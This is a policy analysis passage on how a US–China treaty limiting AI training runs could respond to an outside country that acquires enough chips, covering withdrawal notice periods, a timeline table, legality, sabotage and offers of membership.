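Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of training runs, and a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a run at the limit. This simplifies Finke's scenario, in which China and all NATO members have signed. He recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction time so far.

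In the example below, the newcomer starts by building a data center, which takes four months. It then trains its first model for three months, an invented figure, and spends another three months training a second model that exceeds the limit. The two powers already have data centers, but they must wait out the notice period before training a model above the limit. That training also takes them three months.

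| Months from the start | If the two powers notice after one month | If they notice after four months |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer draws level | 7 | 7 |
| Notice period ends | 5 | 8 |
| The two powers finish a stronger model | 8 | 11 |
| Newcomer finishes a stronger model | 10 | 10 |

If the two powers detect the newcomer early, they are level with it for a month and then move ahead, but it overtakes them if they detect it only when the building is finished. With a six-month notice period, even early detection would produce only a tie.

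Withdrawal would probably be legal. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows it in rare cases when circumstances change fundamentally, and Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the two powers could be such a case. But the outsider would then have ended the two powers' agreement without doing anything to either of them, and all three would be racing.

The two powers could instead try to stop the project. An embargo would come too late, because the newcomer already has its chips. They could sabotage the data center during construction, but Washington would hesitate if the newcomer were an ally, and Beijing might then act alone. By the seventh month, the newcomer could have copies of its model in several places, and these would survive the destruction of the data center. Bombing China's plants in September 1964 would likewise have missed the finished test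 device. If the newcomer also published the model, anyone with enough chips could run it, and a deal with the newcomer's government could no longer contain it.

They could also offer the newcomer a seat on their council and a share of future chips if it accepted the same limits. The offer would be most attractive before the newcomer had spent months training a model, so this also depends on early detection. But other countries could learn that approaching the limit earns a seat. The NPT's cutoff date avoided this problem, but a similar rule here would shut out the one country whose cooperation the two powers needed. China did not join the NPT until 1992, while in this example the two powers would have only six months to bring the newcomer in before it caught up, even if they noticed it after one month.
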